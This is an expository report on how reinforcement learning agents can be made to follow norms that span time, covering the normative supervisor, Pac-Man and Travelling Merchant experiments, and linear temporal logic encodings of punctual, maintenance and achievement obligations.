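# Norms about later states in reinforcement learning, and the logics for stating them

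## Reinforcement learning agents and norms that reach over time

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use this method for playing games, controlling robots and driving vehicles. A norm is a rule about ideal behaviour that may come from law, morality or custom. Examples include stopping at a red light, helping an injured person and staying in the right lane when not passing. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give these examples in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* and point out that such an agent puts high reward above everything else, so it will tend to learn to break a norm if doing so earns more reward.

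Keeping an agent safe is not enough. A self-driving car can avoid every collision and still drive so oddly or rudely that the people around it react dangerously, as Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) points out. Some norms are also harder to follow than others because they cover a longer period. "Never exceed 50 km/h in the city" applies to each moment separately, while "Be at the market before sundown" applies to a whole afternoon, most of which can pass without an apparent violation.

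The study of such norms in learning agents grew out of deontic logic, program verification and safe reinforcement learning. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. By the 1960s, deontic logicians knew that their simpler systems handled some norms badly, including contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only when someone has violated another duty. In 1977, Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into program verification as a language for stating what a running program must always or eventually do. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning later used that language to state constraints on agents. Deontic logic was the last of these to be applied to learning agents. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that existing attempts to build "ethical" learning agents had largely ignored the complications that deontic logicians study.

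### The environment and what the agent learns

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. Norms need one addition to it, a list of the basic facts true in each state, and the result is a labelled Markov decision process (labelled MDP):

⟨S, A, Pr, L, R⟩

Here S is the set of states, and A gives the actions open to the agent in each state. Pr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. L(s) is the set of labels on s, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of basic facts such as "at the market" or "the sun is down". R(s, a) is the reward, a single number, for taking action a in state s. Pr and R depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The reward can therefore depend on whether the agent visited the market an hour ago only if the state records the visit.

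As the agent moves, it passes through a sequence of label sets called the trace, and norms about time are statements about this trace. Many norms concern acts as well as situations ("do not cut wood"), so the trace has to show what the agent did as well as what was true. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adds the chosen action to the labels at each step. (A restraining bolt, in this literature, is a set of temporal formulas with rewards attached.) *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), which uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), puts the labels on pairs of state and action instead.

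All of this assumes that the labels are given. That is easy to arrange in a computer game, where the program already records which cell is the market. A robot with a camera has to work out from pixels that a pedestrian is at the crossing, and Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the assumption would be strong in many real problems. They suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection, could supply the labels. This separates labelling from norm compliance, but an agent with a faulty detector would then follow the norms based on incorrect labels.

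A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state:

π : S → Act

where Act is the set of all actions. (Some methods use policies that give probabilities over actions; the simpler kind is enough here.) To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less:

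V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

E is the expected value, R₀ is the reward for the first step from s, R₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps ahead adds about 35 to the value of the present state. Penalties shrink at the same rate, so the later a norm violation comes, the less its penalty lowers that value.

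The agent cannot choose an action from state values alone unless it knows where each action leads. It therefore learns a slightly different quantity, Q^π(s, a), the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments on the merchant game below, starts with rough estimates of Q for the best policy and corrects one of them after every step:

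Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 20, the step brings a reward of 50, and the best estimate in the next state is 100. With γ at 0.9, the new target is 50 + 90 = 140. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way there, from 20 to 32. Repeated updates carry the effect of a distant reward back, state by state, to the estimates for the actions that lead to it. During training the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries a random one, because otherwise it would never learn more about routes it rejected early.

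Q-learning is model-free. The agent observes its current state, the available actions, and then the reward and the next state. It does not know the transition probabilities or the reward function in advance, and it never builds a table of them. A planner with a model could compute the best policy before the first move, but a model-free agent learns that a cell is dangerous by entering it. Similarly, if penalties are its only source of information about norms, it has to violate a norm during training, or at least do something close to it, to learn about that norm.

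### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

An obligation O(p) requires p to be true, and a prohibition F(p) requires p to be false. F(p) is therefore the same as O(¬p), and many authors use "obligation" for both. Most norms are conditional. O(p|q) means "p is obligatory when q". For example, if p is "the door is locked" and q is "it is night", then O(p|q) is the obligation to lock the door at night. The condition q is the trigger, and once it holds, the unconditional obligation O(p) is in force.

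Permission, P(p), has two senses. In the weak sense, p is permitted whenever no norm forbids it. In the strong sense, someone explicitly grants the permission, and it suspends a duty that would otherwise apply. This second sense, permission as exception, is the one that matters for learning agents. For example, Neufeld and colleagues gave their agent a ban on felling trees, with a permission for anyone who has no wood at all. Nobody can violate a permission, so a person who may enter a room but stays outside has done nothing wrong.

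Other norms define terms without commanding anything. Neufeld's example is that driving at 65 km/h counts as speeding. Such norms are necessary because a prohibition on speeding is of no use to an agent whose labels describe only velocities.

### One step or a stretch of the trace

Violations of some norms can be identified from a single step. A cyclist who must wear a helmet while riding violates this duty whenever they ride without one, regardless of what happened earlier. Under Neufeld's test, a trace violates O(p|q) if it contains a state-action pair in which q is true and p is false, so one can check the pairs one at a time, in any order.

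That test can fail when a norm has a deadline. A merchant who is on the road after sunset has not violated the norm if they sold everything at the market at noon and then walked on, but has violated it if they never reached the market. The labels may well be identical in the two cases. Similarly, under the norm "keep your distance until the convoy has passed", being close to a lorry is a violation only if the convoy has started to go by and has not finished, which a snapshot of one lorry may not show.

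The merchant's failure becomes final at sunset, and the driver's violation happens at the moment of coming too close, but recognising either one requires history that the single step does not contain. A norm of this sort is temporally extended, meaning that its fulfilment or violation depends on a stretch of the trace.

The recent papers use three kinds of obligation, following a 2007 classification by Governatori and colleagues. The kinds differ in what they require between the trigger and the deadline.

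A punctual obligation, O(p|q), must be met at the moment it is triggered. It has no separate deadline and recurs at every step at which the trigger is true. The duty to wear a bicycle helmet is one example.

A maintenance obligation, written O^M_d(p|q), requires p to stay true from the moment q occurs until the deadline d. For example, an airline passenger must keep the seat belt fastened from the time the sign lights up until it goes off. Any lapse in between is a violation, and a passenger who unbuckles twice violates the same obligation twice.

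An achievement obligation, O^A_d(p|q), is less demanding. It requires p to become true at least once after the trigger q and before the deadline d. For example, someone who borrows a library book must return it before the due date, but keeping it on any given day before then is not in itself a violation.

If its deadline never comes, a maintenance obligation never lapses, while an achievement obligation can never be violated because it is never too late to fulfil it. An agent that could keep postponing the deadline could therefore avoid violating an achievement obligation without ever doing what it requires.

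The names vary across the literature. Neufeld calls the helmet duty a maintenance obligation and leaves achievement obligations aside, whereas the papers from 2024 onward call the same duty punctual and keep "maintenance" for duties that last until a deadline. This report uses the later terms.

### The Travelling Merchant

Much of the work on these norms uses a small game, the Travelling Merchant, which Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni introduced in 2022. It adapts an older resource-gathering game that researchers had used to study agents with several aims at once.

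The map is a grid with the merchant's home on one side and the market on the other. Some cells between them have trees, which yield wood, or rocks, which yield ore. Others are dangerous, and bandits attack there. The merchant can move north, south, east or west, and it can extract the resource in a cell with a tree or a rock. When bandits attack, it can end the attack by fighting or by negotiating, which means handing over its goods with the action "unload". It can also try to escape, but this always fails because the experiments set the chance of failure to 1. The merchant cannot step straight back into the cell it just left, but it can still walk in a loop.

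The task rewards the merchant for each resource it gathers and again for each item it unloads at the market, and penalises it for unloading anywhere else. In a small example map from Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant gets 50 points per extraction and 100 per item delivered. It starts in a dangerous cell, with a rock and a tree on the way to the market. If it takes only the ore, the task reward is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, or about 75 with γ at 0.9. If it takes the wood as well, the reward is worth 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, or about 143, so any norm against felling trees has to overcome an incentive of about 68. On the full map, after 3,000 training episodes (runs of the game) with no norms, the merchant settled on the route with the most resources and fought its way through the dangerous cells.

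Each state has labels for the type of cell (`at_home`, `at_market`, `at_tree`, `at_danger` and so on), whether bandits are attacking, and what is in the merchant's inventory. The version in Neufeld's dissertation had no clock. The later versions add the label `sundown`, which is true when the sun is down, so the merchant can be given a deadline.

Two norms for this game will recur. The first is to reach the market before sundown:

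O^A_sundown(at_market | at_home)

It is an achievement obligation. Being at home triggers it, sundown is the deadline, and a single visit to the market in between fulfils it. The second is to stay out of dangerous areas:

F(at_danger)

This prohibition has no trigger and no deadline, and one step into a dangerous cell violates it.

On the map that Neufeld and colleagues used in 2025, the merchant cannot keep both, because the way to the market runs through a dangerous cell. When trained with the prohibition alone, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ran out, so it committed no violations but sold nothing. The sundown norm conflicts with the task more gradually. Each detour to one more tree or rock brings in reward and violates nothing by itself, but a merchant that makes enough of them arrives after dark.

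## Why rules on single actions miss norms about later states

The most direct way to make an agent follow norms is to check each action just before the agent takes it and block any that breaks a rule. Such a check would not stop the merchant from arriving after dark, because no single detour breaks the sundown norm. The normative supervisor, which Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced in 2021, is a well-developed check of this kind. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) describe in detail how it works and test it on the arcade game Pac-Man in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*.

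### How the normative supervisor works

The supervisor is a separate program that runs between the agent's sensors and its policy. The policy is already trained and contains nothing about norms. At every step, the supervisor receives the current state and the list of available actions, and passes a shorter list to the policy.

To shorten the list, it first turns the state and the norms into a theory in defeasible deontic logic, in which a conclusion stands only as long as no exception or stronger rule overturns it. The theory has four parts:

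⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩

F holds the facts about the present state. R_O holds the rules that set obligations, prohibitions and permissions, R_C holds the rules that define terms ("x counts as y"), and > ranks rules that conflict.

In Pac-Man, the player's character moves through a maze eating food pellets while ghosts wander about. A ghost that catches Pac-Man ends the game. If Pac-Man eats a special "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and it can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids this:

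⇒_O ¬eat

The arrow marks a rule that exceptions can defeat, and the subscript O means that its conclusion is an obligation. "Eat" is not something the agent can do directly, since its only actions are North, South, East, West and Stop. Another rule therefore carries the prohibition down to a move:

scared, ghost_north, O(¬eat) ⇒_O ¬North

If a scared ghost is within reach to the north and eating it is forbidden, moving north is forbidden too. The ghosts move at random, so the rule covers any move that could lead to eating one.

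A theorem prover called SPINdle then works out what follows. Roughly, it accepts an obligation if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. The supervisor removes each action that the prover has shown to be forbidden, and the policy picks the remaining action with the highest Q estimate.

Sometimes nothing remains. The supervisor then looks for a "lesser evil". For each action in turn it adds the assumption that this action is obligatory, runs the prover again, and computes a score:

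score = rules applied − rules defeated

Rules whose conditions do not hold do not affect the score. The actions with the highest score go to the policy, which breaks any ties. This procedure can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so standing still, and replayed a recorded position in which every move risked eating one. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only Stop.

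### The Pac-Man tests

The main tests used a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. The agent trained for 250 games with no norms and learned to hunt scared ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues then ran batches of 1,000 games under different norms.

| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
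| Eat no ghosts, keep off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, keep out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

Under the vegan norm alone, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740, and it won as often as before. Its score was lower because it earned fewer points from ghosts.

The supervisor's log shows the cause of the 43. In nearly every violation, Pac-Man stood in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on either side, so every available action risked eating one. The only exception, which came up once in two thousand games, was a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. Neufeld and colleagues proved that no other position in the game leaves the vegan Pac-Man without a compliant action. So the supervisor never let through a violation that the agent could still avoid at that moment. But Pac-Man had eaten the power pellet that made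 the ghosts edible and had walked into those corridors, and none of those earlier moves broke the norm.

One remedy is to forbid the earlier moves as well. The last two rows of the table show the results. Banning the power pellets cut the win rate from about 91% to 14%, even though Pac-Man does not need them to win. The ban created four new places where ghosts could corner Pac-Man. The policy had also been trained without the ban, so it kept ranking the blocked move highest. The supervisor then made it use its second-ranked move, which was sometimes Stop, and Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it. The wider ban put some food pellets out of reach, which made winning impossible.

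Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of planning, together with the complete separation of the policy from the ethical reasoning, "prevented it from thinking ahead". *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, repeats the criticism and describes the supervisor as a guard against immediate violations.

### Six moves to the market

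A small calculation shows how an agent can fail to meet a norm even though no single action breaks it. Suppose the merchant starts at home, six moves from the market, and the sun is down from step 10. The merchant must therefore arrive by step 9, so it has nine actions. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failed move leaves the merchant where it was. An idle step is any action used for something else, such as extracting wood.

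With k idle steps the merchant has 9 − k attempts at moving, and at least six must succeed. After two idle steps, for example, it has seven attempts and can afford one failure:

0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.478 + 0.372 = 0.850

| Idle steps | Attempts at moving | Failures it can afford | Chance of arriving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.962 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.531 |
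| 4 | 5 | none | 0 |

The first idle step lowers the merchant's chance of complying with the norm by 3 percentage points, the second by 11, the third by 32, and the fourth by the remaining 53. After the fourth, the merchant is certain to violate the norm, even though the sun is still up and the violation itself is some steps away.

A check on single actions uses the same two facts at each of the four stops: the merchant is at a tree and the sun is up. The merchant has not yet missed the deadline, so "extract" is still permitted, and the policy chooses it because wood earns a reward. At step 10 the violation is complete whatever the merchant does next, so a lesser-evil score cannot favor one action over another. A rule against gathering wood in the last step before sunset would help only if the merchant were already next to the market.

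Someone could write a stricter rule that forbids idling whenever too few steps remain, but they would have to calculate the chance of success from every position at every time, and the labels would have to include the time and the distance. They would also have to choose a cut-off, because "Be at the market before sundown" does not specify whether a 15% risk of being late is acceptable. Such a rule can work, and shields automate the calculation, but the planning then happens before the agent receives the rule.

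### Memory and foresight

To follow the sundown norm, an agent needs a record showing that leaving home brought the duty into force and whether the merchant has been to the market since. It also needs an estimate of what it can still reach from where it is. A system can have either one without the other.

The supervisor's lack of memory shows most clearly in a later piece of engineering. To avoid calling the theorem prover at every step, Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, computed all its verdicts in advance and stored them in a table:

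filter : 2^AP × Act → ℕ

AP is the vocabulary of labels, so 2^AP is the set of all combinations of labels. For each combination and each action, the table gives a number of violations. The table took 484 milliseconds to build and cut training time by more than 99%. The number of violations depends only on the current labels and the action, not on what happened before. Two merchants on the road after dark with empty bags get the same number for the same action, even if only one of them has been to the market.

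A supervisor that checks single actions can fail solely because it lacks memory. Suppose a car passes a sign that forbids overtaking until a second sign lifts the ban. Halfway between the signs the car comes up behind a lorry, and the labels are "lorry ahead, other lane clear", the same as on an open road. A supervisor that kept no record of the first sign would allow the car to overtake. Storing a single fact ("inside the zone") would be enough to prevent this. Foresight would not help, because the car can always stay behind the lorry and so never reaches a state where it has to break the ban.

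Neufeld and colleagues gave the supervisor stored facts of this kind. In one version, Pac-Man was forbidden to eat ghosts until it had eaten one. The supervisor kept a record of the first violation for the rest of the game, and an exception then lifted the ban. In 1,000 games Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts but committed only 55 violations, because the other 42 were eaten after the ban was lifted. Automata provide a systematic way to keep such records.

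The stored fact did not let Pac-Man look ahead, and it still got caught between ghosts. There were 12 more violations in 1,000 games than the 43 or so under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues attribute the increase to the rewards that the learner collected once eating was allowed, although a difference this small could also be chance.

A supervisor can also fail solely because it lacks foresight. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a self-driving car whose route crosses a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops it at the entrance, and it has to turn back and find another way. The 2024 paper supposes that the road leading there is one-way, so the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. Both prohibitions apply at all times and depend only on where the car is and what it does, so the car doesn't need to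 remember anything. To avoid violating either one, it needed to choose a different road several turns earlier.

The sundown norm requires both memory and foresight. A merchant with foresight but no memory might hurry back to a market it had already visited. One with memory but no foresight would keep gathering wood all afternoon, even though it had correctly recorded that it had not yet been to the market.

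### Using the supervisor during training

The supervisor can also give feedback instead of blocking actions. In Neufeld's 2022 paper, the agent learns from a second reward function alongside the one for its task:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that a is forbidden in s, and 0 otherwise

The agent keeps a separate set of Q estimates for these penalties. Since a Q estimate includes discounted later penalties, a turn that tends to end between two ghosts gets a bad estimate even though the turn itself is allowed. The agent then combines these estimates with those for the task, either as a weighted sum or by putting compliance first and using the task estimates only to break ties.

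Neufeld tried this in a miniature maze with one ghost, using 9,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. Both ways of combining the estimates gave identical results.

| Use of the supervisor | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Blocking actions only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Training only | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Blocking actions stopped the violations but made the agent play much worse. Training didn't hurt its play but left one ghost in six. Combining the two did well on both measures, and Neufeld's dissertation also recommends it.

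In the full-sized maze, the differences were smaller. Per 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts with blocking alone, 34 with training alone and 21 with both. The gap between 43 and 34 is too small to show that training alone is better than blocking alone. These agents combined their estimates as a weighted sum. When Neufeld put compliance strictly first in this maze, Pac-Man stayed at its starting point, where it could not violate any norm.

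A flat penalty of −1 also gives every option the same penalty once a violation is unavoidable. Neufeld showed this in 2024 with a "pacifist" merchant, which must stay out of dangerous areas but must negotiate if bandits attack it there. The only way through was dangerous, so the merchant had already committed a violation by entering. Fighting and negotiating then had equal penalties, and the merchant fought because fighting let it keep its goods.

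The solution was to count violations. The agent first keeps the actions with the best long-run compliance estimate. It narrows these to the actions that commit the fewest violations now, then takes the one that is best for its task. With this change, the merchant handed over its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it also entered one it could have avoided, because the way around led through two others. A supervisor that only blocked actions would have forbidden it from entering that area.

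However, the count only breaks ties. The long-run estimate still includes a penalty of one point for each step with a violation, however many norms it breaks. An agent could therefore prefer one step that breaks five norms to two steps that break one each.

Training in this way gives the agent foresight, but the supervisor still bases penalties on single steps. To penalise the late merchant, it would need a rule that its labels can express. The closest punctual rule is O(at_market | sundown), which requires the merchant to be at the market whenever the sun is down. That rule would also penalise a merchant who finished at the market at noon and moved on, and it would teach the agent to wait there until dark, which the original norm does not require. Neufeld states that the supervisor cannot accommodate temporal obligations and leaves them to future work.

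### The case for rules on single actions

Despite these limits, one advantage of checking single actions, which training does not easily match, is that people can see why the system did what it did. For each violation, the supervisor records the state, the norms in force and the available actions. Neufeld and colleagues used these records to find out why a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which only had to spare the blue ghost, had eaten it. Pac-Man and the ghost had stepped onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the game made the ghost edible before deciding who ate whom, so Pac-Man's move had broken no rule at the time. After finding this gap, the researchers wrote a new rule to keep Pac-Man away from such encounters. They could not show that the rule helped, since a better-trained agent later ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games with or without it.

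There is much less to inspect in a trained policy. Neufeld points out that the only information about the norms in its Q estimates is how likely violations are from a given point. If the agent misbehaves, an engineer can run the supervisor on that state to find out whether the action broke a norm, but not why the agent learned to choose it. Correcting the norms then requires retraining from scratch.

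The supervisor lets people change the norms without changing the policy. In one of Neufeld's 2022 tests, a new permission allowed Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The agent with the blocking supervisor ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent that learned from penalties under the same permission kept avoiding both colours, because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing blue from orange. After Neufeld gave it separate inputs for each colour, it ate blue ghosts freely, but it also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. The supervisor enforces a new norm at once, but a policy that never trained with the norm may play badly under it, as the power-pellet ban shows.

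A check at each step is also enough for punctual norms. Neufeld and colleagues tried the supervisor on two such sets of norms for the merchant. Under the ban on felling trees, which exempts anyone who has no wood, the merchant took wood from only one tree. Under the pacifist norms, it entered the one dangerous area it could not avoid, gave the bandits its goods, and went around the other dangerous area.

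## Writing the norms in linear temporal logic

Stating a norm such as "be at the market before sundown" requires a language whose sentences are true or false of a whole trace, such as linear temporal logic (LTL). The simplest LTL formulas are the model's labels, such as `at_market`. LTL combines formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to later steps.

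### The operators

Two temporal operators are basic, next (○) and until (U):

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

Here p is any label, and φ stands for any formula. The other operators are abbreviations, with ⊤ for a formula that is true everywhere:

◇φ = ⊤ U φ

□φ = ¬◇¬φ

φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ)

| Operator | Formula | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| Next | ○φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| Until | φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1 |
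| Eventually | ◇φ | φ is true at step i or some later step |
| Always | □φ | φ is true at step i and every later step |
| Release | φ R ψ | ψ is true from step i up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or forever if φ never is |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

Suppose the merchant is at home at step 0, at a tree at steps 1 and 2, and at the market from step 3 on. Then "○ at_tree" is true at steps 0 and 1 but false at step 2. "◇ at_market" is true at every step, while "□ at_market" is true only from step 3. "at_tree U at_market" is false at step 0, where the merchant is in neither place, and true at steps 1 and 2. It is also true at step 3, because the merchant is already at the market and so doesn't need to be at a tree first.

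Release differs from until in two ways. "at_market R ¬sundown" requires the sun to be up through the step in which the merchant arrives, whereas "¬sundown U at_market" allows it to set in that step. If the merchant never arrives, the until formula is false, but the release formula is true if the sun never sets.

The order of the arguments to until and release is easy to get wrong. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define until as above but swap its arguments when they explain it in words. *LeanLTL* (2025), which describes a framework for temporal logics in a proof assistant, reverses the table's order for release. Under the wrong convention, a seat-belt rule would require the sign to stay off until the passenger buckled up.

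### When the trace ends

LTL describes infinite traces, but a training episode ends. LTLf applies the same operators to finite traces, and its definitions differ only in requiring that every step they refer to exists. At the last step, ○φ is false whatever φ is, so "○ at_market" and "○ ¬at_market" are both false, which cannot happen in LTL. LTLf therefore often includes a second operator, weak next (N), which is always true at the last step.

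The choice between the two matters when a deadline is a number of steps. Suppose a library recalls a book and the borrower has two steps to return it:

□(recall → (return ∨ ○(return ∨ ○ return)))

If the run ends one step after the recall and the book is still out, this formula is false, although the borrower had a step left to return it. Replacing ○ with N makes the formula true.

On a finite trace, "always" means "until the end of the run", and "eventually" means "by the end of the run". Combining the two operators can change a formula's meaning more. On an infinite trace, "□◇ at_market" means that the merchant is at the market infinitely often, and "◇□ at_market" means that it eventually stays there forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace both formulas mean only that the merchant is at the market at the last step. An engineer who moves a formula unchanged from LTL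 to LTLf may therefore change its meaning.

### The three obligations as formulas

From here on, b is the trigger, a is the duty and d is the deadline. In the learning formulas, a was an action. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues wrote a compliance specification for each kind of obligation. A compliance specification is a formula that is true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation, and its negation is the violation specification.

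| Obligation | Compliance | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | □(b → a) | ◇(b ∧ ¬a) |
| Maintenance | □(b → (d R a)) | ◇(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a)) |
| Achievement | □(b → (a R ¬d)) | ◇(b ∧ (¬a U d)) |

These formulas define when a trace complies with a norm or violates it. LTL has no operator for obligation, so the formulas do not express that anything is obligatory.

For maintenance, the negation goes as follows:

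¬□(b → (d R a)) = ◇(b ∧ ¬(d R a)) = ◇(b ∧ (¬d U ¬a))

A conditional that is not always true fails at some step, and there its condition b is true and its consequence is false. The second equality is the definition of release. In words, the trigger occurs at some step, and from then on the deadline does not come before the duty lapses. For achievement, the trigger occurs and the duty remains undone until the deadline arrives. The sundown norm has this violation specification:

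◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown))

The ban on dangerous areas needs only "◇ at_danger".

"Keep your distance until the convoy has passed" is written with release, even though English uses "until", because the operator U also requires the convoy to pass. If the convoy broke down and blocked the road forever, the formula "distance U passed" would be false of a driver who stayed well back the whole time. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, separate the two requirements in "until": the first condition must not fail before the second comes true, and the second must eventually come true. A maintenance obligation places only the first requirement on the driver.

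### Five-step traces

For a punctual obligation, let b be "riding" and a be "wearing a helmet". The norm is violated if ◇(b ∧ ¬a) is true. If a cyclist rides at steps 1 to 3 and wears a helmet throughout, the formula is false. If the helmet is off at step 2, the formula is true, even if the cyclist puts it back on at step 3. A cyclist who rides only at step 4, the last of the run, and does so without a helmet also violates the norm, because the duty at that step doesn't extend to later ones.

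In the maintenance traces below for the airline passenger, b means the sign lights up, a means the belt is fastened, and d means the sign goes off. Each cell lists what is true at that step.

| Maintenance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt on until the sign goes off | a, b | a | a | a, d | – | No |
| Belt off in between | a, b | a | – | a | a, d | Yes, step 2 |
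| Belt off as the sign goes off | a, b | a | a | d | – | Yes, step 3 |
| Sign on and off in one step | – | – | a, b, d | – | – | No |
| Run ends with the sign on | a, b | a | a | a | a | No |

In the third row, the lapse and the deadline occur at the same step. This is a violation, because ¬d U ¬a requires the deadline to be absent only before the lapse. The duty therefore includes the step of the deadline, one step more than many people would understand by "until the sign goes off". Writing the violation as ◇(b ∧ (¬d U (¬a ∧ ¬d))) excludes that step from the duty.

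When the trigger comes at the deadline, as in the fourth row, the duty lasts only for that step. If the belt were off at step 2, the trace would violate the norm. A run may stop before the deadline without violating the norm, as in the last row, as long as the passenger has kept the belt on until then.

In the achievement obligation, b means the merchant is at home, a means it is at the market, and d means the sun is down.

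| Achievement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time | b | – | a | – | d | No |
| Never arrives | b | – | – | – | d | Yes, step 4 |
| Arrives as the sun goes down | b | – | – | – | a, d | Yes, step 4 |
| At home after dark | – | – | – | – | b, d | Yes, step 4 |
| Run ends in daylight | b | – | – | – | – | No |
| Sells, then goes home | b | a | b | – | d | Yes, step 4 |

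Arriving in the same step as the deadline is too late, because ¬a has to be true only at the steps before d. This matches a strict reading of "before sundown." A designer who wants to allow arrival in that step can write ◇(b ∧ (¬a U (d ∧ ¬a))) instead.

A merchant who is at home when the sun is already down violates the norm at once, with no time to comply. When the trigger comes at the deadline, the original formula is true, marking a violation, even if the duty is done in that same step, because ¬a U d is true as soon as d is. The lenient version avoids this second problem, but a merchant who is at home after dark still violates the norm.

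In the fifth row the merchant has not reached the market, but the sun is still up when the run ends, so there is no violation. Someone who wants to count this as a failure could add a second possibility:

◇(b ∧ ((¬a U d) ∨ □¬a))

This works only after the run finishes. After step 0, the merchant is at home and has not been to the market, so the formula is already true of the trace so far.

The sixth row shows a more serious gap between the norm and the formula. The merchant has sold its goods by step 1 and is home again by step 2. Being at home triggers the duty, so the duty applies again and the merchant would have to make another trip before dark. Hardly anyone giving the original instruction would mean this. A narrower trigger, such as "at home at dawn", removes the problem, provided there is a label for dawn.

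A deadline can be a score instead of a time. Neufeld and colleagues in 2026 gave Pac-Man an achievement obligation that began at a score of 0 and required it to eat a ghost before the score reached 100. A ghost is worth 200 points, so eating one usually takes the score past 100 in the same move. If the labels for eating a ghost and reaching 100 points fell on the same step, Pac-Man would violate the norm by doing what it required. The trained agents kept this norm in most games and finished with far more than 100 points, so the labels in the experiment cannot have clashed this way. But the formula does not prevent the clash, so whoever writes the labels has to prevent it.

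### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Each violation above becomes final at some step, but some norms can be violated without any such step. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, make this difference precise with bad prefixes. A finite trace x is a bad prefix for a property if no infinite continuation of x satisfies the property. A property is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix.

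"Never enter a dangerous area" is a safety property. Once the merchant enters a dangerous cell, the trace up to that step is a bad prefix, and nothing the merchant does later can make the full trace satisfy the norm.

A liveness property is one that no finite trace rules out. As Alpern and Schneider define it, every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. One of their examples is guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually gets a response. The merchant's version would be "after being at home, go to the market some day":

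□(at_home → ◇ at_market)

A merchant that has wandered among the trees for a thousand steps has not yet violated this norm, because it could still go to the market. If it wanders forever, it violates the norm, but no observer can establish that from finitely many steps.

Adding sundown as a deadline makes the norm a safety property. If a trace violates the norm, there is a step i at which the merchant is at home and a step j at which the sun is down, with no visit to the market from i to j − 1. The trace up to step j already contains the violation, and no continuation can undo it, so it is a bad prefix.

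The operators in a formula often show which kind of property it expresses. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, divide them into two groups. "Eventually" and "until" need something to happen within finitely many steps, while "always" and "release" are true unless something goes wrong within finitely many steps. If a, b and d contain no temporal operators, all three compliance specifications can be written with "not" applied only to a, b and d and with no temporal operators except □ and R, which is enough to make them safety properties. Their violation specifications use only the temporal operators ◇ and U, so whenever one of them is true, a finite part of the trace proves it.

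A duty to act "some day" also differs from an achievement obligation whose deadline never comes, because nobody can violate the latter. If the sun never sets, a merchant who wanders forever complies with the sundown norm but violates the "some day" norm.

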